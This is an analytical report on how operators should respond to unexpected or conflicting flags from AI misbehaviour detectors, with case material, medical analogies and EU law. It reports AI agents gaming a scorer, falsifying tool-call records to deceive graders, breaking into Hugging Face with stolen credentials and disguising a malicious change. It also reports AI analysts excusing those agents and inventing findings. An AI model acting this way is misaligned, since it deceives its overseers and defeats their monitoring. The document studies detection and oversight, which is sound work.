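The investigators had to reconstruct the attack from records that some of the agents had tried to falsify. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had cheated, so they found ways to make the transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied.

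The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR can't rule out subtler cases, because a successful falsification might leave no trace. Its automated search also missed some falsified calls that the investigators knew about from other evidence, so the true share is probably above 7%.

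OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with METR's. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR says the false outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two organisations may have looked at different logs or different attempts, but neither report resolves the discrepancy. Until somebody compares the logs directly, an overseer should not assume that the record of an agent's commands is reliable.

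The agents' reasoning was a better source on this point. METR found no sign that the agents wanted to alter it, and they often wrote plainly that they hoped to deceive the scorer. They also had to take visible steps to set up the falsification. A detector that reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, could therefore detect the preparations even if the commands that followed were unreliable.

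The records also had gaps. METR believes it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board, and some of the rest disappeared when the agents' virtual computers reset. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough access to edit it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents edited the board, but it did not have the July 19 transcripts to check.

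### AI analysts that took the agent's side

Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens each. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them.

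METR found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

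The bias probably made the agents look less deceptive than they were, but METR also worries that the analysts exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents' work was. One analyst also left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR estimates that it accounted for about 5% of the agents. An analyst built on the same model as the agent under study may share its blind spots. METR saw no case of an analyst lying but is not confident it would have noticed one.

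The two reports also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes the agents mainly as cheats looking for answers online. METR concludes that they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR's AI analysts classified 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 of the agents and an interest in solutions or earlier transcripts in 89. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

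METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and it says the two motives were often hard to separate. The distinction still matters for choosing detectors, because a monitor trained to detect stolen answers could miss an agent that is trying to learn how its work will be graded.

METR's understanding also changed as it received more data. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later nearly 1,200 chosen because the agent had interacted with the message board. The first set was bound to make the attack look more central to the agents' activity. With the larger set, METR could trace messages to individual agents, and it discovered that a name it had taken for a project stage belonged to one of the main coordinators.

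### Late discovery and late notification

In the case involving the portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, the access reportedly took place on June 18, 2026. Nobody discovered it until August, six to eleven weeks later, and the government was not told until September 10.

Notification took a further ten days to almost six weeks. A company may need some of that time, but the dates alone can't show how much was spent investigating what happened, getting the news to the right people or deciding whether to notify the government. A better detector could have shortened only the first delay.

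### A flag, a ban and no call to the police

OpenAI reportedly flagged and banned a user's account months before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the police. If so, its system had detected something serious enough for a ban, and it is unclear why the company did not also alert the police.

If the staff who banned the account had no way to refer it to someone who could contact the police, the escalation process failed. If someone with that authority considered a referral and decided against it, that decision may or may not have been wrong, depending on what they knew. A ban stops one kind of misuse but doesn't warn anyone else, and afterwards the company may no longer be able to see what the user does.

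The outcome does not prove that the decision was unreasonable. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and one of those users later attacks somebody. Referring every account to the police would give them the names of 9,999 people who were not about to commit an attack, some of them perhaps novelists or frightened teenagers. Since referring none would miss the attacker, the company would need a second assessment to pick out the most dangerous cases. Judging any particular decision would require knowing what the reviewer could see at the time.

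### Selection and hindsight

Companies and journalists write incident reports mostly about cases that ended badly. If a company stopped 49 dangerous runs after an alert and let the fiftieth continue, outsiders would probably read only about the fiftieth. The reports therefore can't show how often detectors catch misbehaviour or how often staff respond well.

They also can't show how often similar warnings turn out to be harmless. Suppose a company receives 100 alerts like the one on June 27 and only one comes before a serious breach. Stopping every run would cause 99 needless interruptions. By the rule for when to investigate a flag, stopping them all would be worthwhile if a breach was more than 99 times as bad as an interruption. The attack on Hugging Face may well have been that bad, but OpenAI has not published the number of similar alerts, so nobody outside the company can make the comparison.

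The signals are also easier to recognize in hindsight. A reader who knows about the July attack can pick the May 12 note out of millions of training transcripts and see where it led. At the time, it was one agent asking for a missing file. OpenAI's technical report says that some of the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says they "should have".

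The May 12 note would have meant little to most reviewers, but by June 27 responders knew that agents were communicating through a hidden channel and using a shared service to get into the network. That was a reason to pause the run, whether or not an attack followed. A company could test this judgement by giving the June 27 file to experienced responders who don't know the outcome, mixed with files from alerts that proved harmless. If most of them would stop the run, the original decision was a mistake that others could have avoided. If they would also stop nearly all the harmless runs, the file didn't distinguish this case from the others.

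## Rules and guidance for unexpected or conflicting flags

Responders often have to act on a flag before they know what caused it. Doctors who order drug tests have the same problem, and they have written guidance for it.

### What doctors do with an unexpected drug test

Patients who take opioids for long-term pain sometimes have urine tests, and the result can surprise the doctor in two ways. It may show a drug that nobody prescribed, or it may fail to show the one the patient is supposed to be taking. Either surprise has at least five possible explanations:

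- The first test was wrong, for example because it reacted to a different molecule.
- The second test was wrong, for example because of a laboratory mistake.
- The tests measured different things. A standard opiate screen doesn't detect methadone, so a patient who takes methadone as prescribed can test negative.
- The detection window had passed, and the drug had already left the urine.
- Somebody altered the record or made an error in it, for example by swapping the sample or entering the wrong birth date.

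In its guideline on prescribing opioids, the US public health agency CDC (2022) advises that before a drug test, clinicians should have a plan for unexpected results, tell the patient what the test should show, and ask whether it might show anything else. If a result is unexpected, they should discuss it with the patient without judgement. The patient may explain that they stopped taking the pills because they no longer helped, which can make a confirmatory test unnecessary. If nothing explains the result, a more specific test on the same sample may be warranted. Clinicians should also confirm any result that will inform a decision with major consequences for the patient.

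The CDC tells clinicians not to dismiss a patient from care because of a drug test result. A dismissed patient may get opioids elsewhere, and the doctor loses the chance to treat an addiction. The CDC mostly recommends responses that make sense even if the result is wrong, such as seeing the patient more often or offering naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. It says clinicians can stop a prescription abruptly only if repeated tests, including confirmatory ones, are negative for the prescribed drug and they have verified that the patient isn't taking it.

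The CDC's reviewers found no studies of whether testing these patients reduces their risk, so the advice rests largely on expert judgement.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The rule against dismissal protects the patient. If an AI company suspends a user's account, the user is in a similar position, because they may lose access to work or turn to a less careful provider. Pausing an agent mainly delays its users, so an operator can do it on much weaker evidence.

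Asking an agent for an explanation also works less well than asking a patient, because an agent can write a plausible reason for a command whether or not it is the real one. Anthropic keeps its agents' explanations away from the detector in auto mode for this reason. An operator can treat the agent's answer as a lead and check it against the records. The person who set the task is closer to the patient's role, since they may be able to confirm that they asked for the deletion.

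Unlike doctors, operators can check a flag by restoring a copy of the agent to the moment before the flagged action and running it again. But Rao and colleagues note that an agent given the same task twice may produce different results, and they cite warnings that a system may behave better when it recognises that somebody is monitoring it. If an agent takes the bad action in one run out of 20, there is a 60% chance that none of ten replays will show it.

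Unlike a drug test result, which concerns one patient, an unexpected flag on one agent is a reason to check other copies of the same model, because thousands of them may share the fault. Laboratories can settle most disputed drug tests with mass spectrometry, but no instrument measures whether an agent meant to deceive.

### A second test does not confirm the flag

Suppose an activation probe flags a coding session, and an LLM judge then reads the transcript and finds nothing wrong. The probe may have reacted to innocent text about hacking, or the judge may have missed something. Both may be right if the probe detected an idea that the agent considered but never wrote down. The agent may also have edited the log. If the judge inspects the agent's files too, the agent may have deleted the important one first.

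A reviewer can first find the passage where the probe's score peaked and check that the judge received it. Comparing the log with a copy that the agent couldn't edit would show whether the log was altered. If the judge received the passage, the developer can run the judge on labelled examples of the same behaviour to see how often it misses them.

A transcript can still be more likely than average to contain misbehaviour after its flag is rejected. In the million-transcript case, the confirmatory test would reject about 49,500 flags. About one in 5,000 of these would be correct, which is twice the base rate. If the test caught only 30% of this kind of misbehaviour instead of 90%, about one in 720 of the rejected flags would be correct.

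The operator can reasonably let the session continue but should keep the transcript and record the flag as unconfirmed instead of cleared. Until someone reviews the flagged passage, the operator can also require approval for commands the agent can't undo.

### The detectors are silent but an outsider reports harm

A company may first hear of a problem from an outsider, such as a hosting firm whose records show an agent logging in with a stolen password. The company's detectors may have missed the login, or they may never have run on that session. Each command may have looked harmless by itself. The hosting firm may also be wrong about whose agent it was. The company may have deleted the logs if the event is old, or an agent with access to them may have changed them.

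The lack of a flag matters only if the detectors covered the session. Suppose the report alone makes misbehaviour 50% likely. If a detector that catches 80% of such cases and flags 5% of innocent sessions raised no flag, the probability would fall to about 17%, which is still high enough to justify an investigation. The estimate should not change if the detector wasn't running.

Investigators can compare the times, network addresses and credentials in the outsider's records with those in their own records, which is how OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July attack. If the company still has the transcript, it can run its detectors on it to find out whether they failed or were never applied.

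In the meantime, the company should stop automatically deleting logs, ask the outsider to keep their own, and revoke any credentials named in the report. These steps take so little effort that there is no reason to wait for confirmation.

Outsiders also need a way to report incidents to the company. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose models. Providers that sign it commit to telling users and other third parties how to report incidents, and to reviewing police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant still found it unclear where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

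### Reasoning and actions point different ways

An agent may write that it is clearing out temporary files and then delete a backup, or write that it could edit the tests to pass them and then solve the problem honestly.

The agent that deleted the backup may have confused two folders or hidden its purpose, or the action detector may have mistaken a temporary file for a backup. With the other agent, the chain-of-thought reader may have mistaken a passing thought for a plan, or the agent may still intend to edit the tests later in the session. The two detectors can disagree and both be correct, since one looks for bad intentions and the other for harmful actions. The command in the transcript may also differ from the one that ran, since METR found falsified tool calls in transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

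The best check is to look at the system. If the backup is missing or the tests have changed and the logged commands don't account for it, the log is unreliable. If the log and the files match, the remaining question is the agent's motive. Replaying the session with clearer instructions may help answer it, because an agent that had only confused two folders would probably stop making the mistake.

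Meanwhile, the operator should block the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning, because the command causes the harm. The agent that only thought about editing tests can keep working, but changes to the test files should need approval. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes chain-of-thought monitoring as promising but in need of more work on how to build and use such monitors, so innocent reasoning is not enough to clear a harmful action.

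### A flag shows behaviour nobody planned for

Some flags fit no category in the response plan. Suppose a detector for data leaks flags an agent that has sent part of its task to another company's AI system. The message may have contained nothing secret, which would make the flag wrong. The user may have allowed outside services. Or the agent may have found a gap in its restrictions, in which case the leak could be the smaller problem. The detector scores only leaks, so a low score doesn't show that the new behaviour is safe.

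The investigator should ask whoever set the task what they had authorised, and work out what the agent gained, such as money, access or a way to communicate. Searching older transcripts for the same pattern can show how common the behaviour is. The earliest case found may not be the first, since older logs may be missing or altered.

As an interim measure, the operator can withdraw the one permission involved, in this case access to outside AI systems, from every agent doing similar work. The operator should also save the transcripts and tell someone with the authority to stop other runs.

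A plan can name who will decide how to respond to an unexpected flag and how quickly, even though nobody can list every surprise in advance. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. These thresholds depend on a baseline of normal behaviour, which a company may not have for a new kind of agent.

### Acting first or confirming first

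The main argument for acting before confirming a flag is that agents can do a great deal while responders investigate, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and some of their actions might destroy evidence. An operator can usually resume a paused agent, so a mistaken pause wastes only some time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe chain-of-thought alerts follows this reasoning.

The argument for confirming first is that most flags may be wrong, as in the million-transcript case, and that sanctions harm people. The CDC warns that false results are not uncommon in drug screening and that clinicians often misread them, with unfair consequences for patients. A wrongly suspended user may miss a deadline, and a mistaken report to the police is even harder to undo.

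Even if the pauses did no other harm, pausing for ten minutes on each of the 50,093 flags would use about 8,300 hours of agents' working time, or 85 hours for each bad transcript. Pausing only after the confirmatory test would use 98 hours in total.

A simple rule is to compare how easily the operator can undo the response with how easily anyone can undo the harm:

| | The harm can be undone | The harm can't be undone |
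|---|---|---|
| **The response can be undone** | An agent makes odd edits to files under version control: let it finish and review | An agent is about to delete backups: pause it, then investigate |
| **The response can't be undone** | A user seems to be sending spam: confirm before deleting the account and its data | A user seems to be planning violence: no clear answer on calling the police |

The rule works well for the backups and the spam, but the company can't use it to decide how to respond to the threat of violence, so it has to estimate the probability and the possible harms. It can also look for a smaller step, such as having an experienced person assess the case within an hour.

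The rule also ignores probability. Taken literally, it would require pausing every agent with even a tiny chance of doing irreversible harm. The cost inequality used earlier to decide when a flag is worth an inquiry avoids this by weighing the odds of misbehaviour against the cost of a mistaken response, which is lower when the response is easy to undo. Suppose misbehaviour costs $10,000, a mistaken pause costs $5 and a mistaken suspension costs $5,000. If either response would prevent the whole loss, a pause is worthwhile when the odds of misbehaviour are better than 1 to 2,000, and a suspension when they are better than 1 to 2. The first detector's flags, at 1 to 510, therefore justify a pause, but even the confirmed flags, at about 1 to 5.7, don't justify a suspension.

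If the operator is going to check the flag anyway, the only harm that pausing can prevent is harm during the check. Whether to pause therefore matters most when the check takes hours, and hardly at all when a fast detector can hold the command until it finishes evaluating it.

Operators also shouldn't assume that stopping an agent is reversible. Stopping one halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A restart can also destroy evidence. OpenAI's restart on July 5 erased the agents' message board. Before pausing an agent, the operator should save its state and records if there is time, and should set a deadline for the review so that a temporary measure doesn't become permanent by neglect.

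### How retesting only the disagreements inflates accuracy

When two detectors conflict, a developer may also want to know which is more accurate. Having experts examine only the disagreements, and assuming the detectors were right whenever they agreed, is an unreliable shortcut. In medicine this is called discrepant analysis, and it usually makes a new test look better than it is.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, includes an example with 220 people. Each person had a new test and an older, imperfect one. The true status comes from a reference standard, the best method available:

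| New test | Old test | People | Truly have the condition | Retested in discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | No |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | No |

The new test caught 44 of the 51 people with the condition, or 86%. Retesting only the nine people on whom the two tests disagreed would find six real cases. Adding the 40 people who tested positive on both, all assumed to have the condition, gives 46 cases, of which the new test would appear to have caught 45, or 98%. This calculation omits the six people with the condition whom both tests missed. It also counts the one healthy person whom both tests called positive as a real case, which lowers the new test's apparent false-positive rate from 0.6% to zero.

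Retesting only the disagreements can turn them into agreements but never the reverse, so the apparent agreement between the tests improves even if the retest is worthless. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. Tossing a coin for each of the nine disagreements would raise the agreement from 95.9% to about 98%.

Hadgu (2001) responds to a claim that the practice introduces little bias into specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. He argues from a published example that the overestimates can be large enough to matter to patients, and that a new test should never help decide who is truly ill. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) also found that the bias usually favours the test, by an amount that depends on the accuracy of the tests involved. Even a change in the false-positive rate as small as the one in the FDA's example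 would matter for an AI detector, because a rate of 0.6% means about 5,900 false flags in a million transcripts.

The bias is likely to be worse for LLM judges because they share so many errors. Suppose an old judge and a new judge review 100 bad transcripts. Both flag 50, the new judge alone flags 8, the old judge alone flags 2, and both miss 40. The new judge's true-positive rate is 58%, but discrepant analysis would leave out the 40 transcripts that both judges missed and estimate the rate as 58 out of 60, or 97%.

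Examining disagreements is still useful for other purposes. In the FDA's example, it shows that the new test was right in eight of the nine conflicts, although it can't show how much more accurate the test is overall. Developers can also use disagreements to improve a judge's instructions, as Transluce did with its disputed verdicts.

To measure accuracy, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommend testing at least some of the cases in which both tests agreed. In the example, researchers could retest everyone with at least one positive result and a random third of the 171 double negatives. They would expect to find two of the six missed cases, and multiplying by three gives the right total. The sample would still have about an 8% chance of including none of the six.

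The FDA also advises against discarding unclear results. It suggests, as one option, calculating the rates twice, once counting the unclear results as positive and once as negative. A developer could do the same with transcripts that a judge marked as too close to call or refused to label.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human confirmation of flags from systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces on camera with a list. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act or make a decision based on a flagged match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law deems the requirement disproportionate.

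If each person independently accepts 10% of wrong matches and 95% of correct ones, the pair will accept 1% of the wrong matches and 90% of the correct ones. That is a good trade-off when a wrong match could lead to an innocent person's arrest. But the article doesn't require the organisation to hide one person's verdict from the other, so their errors may not be independent. The law's explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, who may already trust its result.

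The rule isn't in force yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, the requirements for this group of high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 (Council of the European Union, 2026). The two-person rule also covers only biometric matches, so a company doesn't need two people to agree before it suspends a user over a chatbot conversation.

For notifying authorities, EU rules favour speed over certainty. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets similar ones for the general-purpose models it covers:

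| What happened | High-risk systems | General-purpose models under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, such as harm to health or property | 15 days | 15 days |

A reasonable likelihood that a provider's system caused the harm is enough for a report, and the provider can send an incomplete report and add to it later. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, says that providers have to report what they know and record what is missing. Under the Code, they then update the authorities at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These requirements are consistent with the rule about reversibility, since correcting a mistaken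 report is much easier than undoing an arrest.

The deadlines start at different times. Article 73's outer limit runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Code's limit runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to trace an incident gets more time. OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face by July 17 but did not connect it with its own agents until July 20, so a five-day limit would have expired on July 22 under Article 73's wording and July 25 under the Code's.

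Both sets of rules also affect how a company investigates. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider could normally pause an agent and copy its logs without informing them first, but it might have to inform them before retraining the model. Signatories to the Code keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but it won't include the original transcripts if the company deleted them before it knew about the incident.

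How much Article 73 covers at present is uncertain. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus recital does not mention a delay to Article 73, but it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, perhaps few systems will clearly fall under the duty. The Code is based on a separate part of the Act, which already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

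### Why plans are often missing

The March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues surveys problems but sets no rules. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. Several of these problems would make the checks described above hard to carry out.

Investigators need logs to compare detectors with other evidence, but AI systems often run across many machines, and participants had trouble collecting the logs in one place. According to one paper in the survey, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Two logs may therefore appear to conflict when they differ only in timing.

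Sharing records with an outsider is even harder. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises of privacy to business customers may also prevent sharing. Participants mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents and asked how anyone could trust a company's checks on its own compliance.

The procedures that developers have described do not fully cover the four situations. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers alerts from only one type of monitor. Anthropic's limit on refusals in auto mode covers an agent that keeps hitting the same barrier, but not detectors that disagree. A company could find the gaps in its own plan by giving its responders an invented case of each situation and timing how long they take to save the logs and reach somebody who can stop the run.
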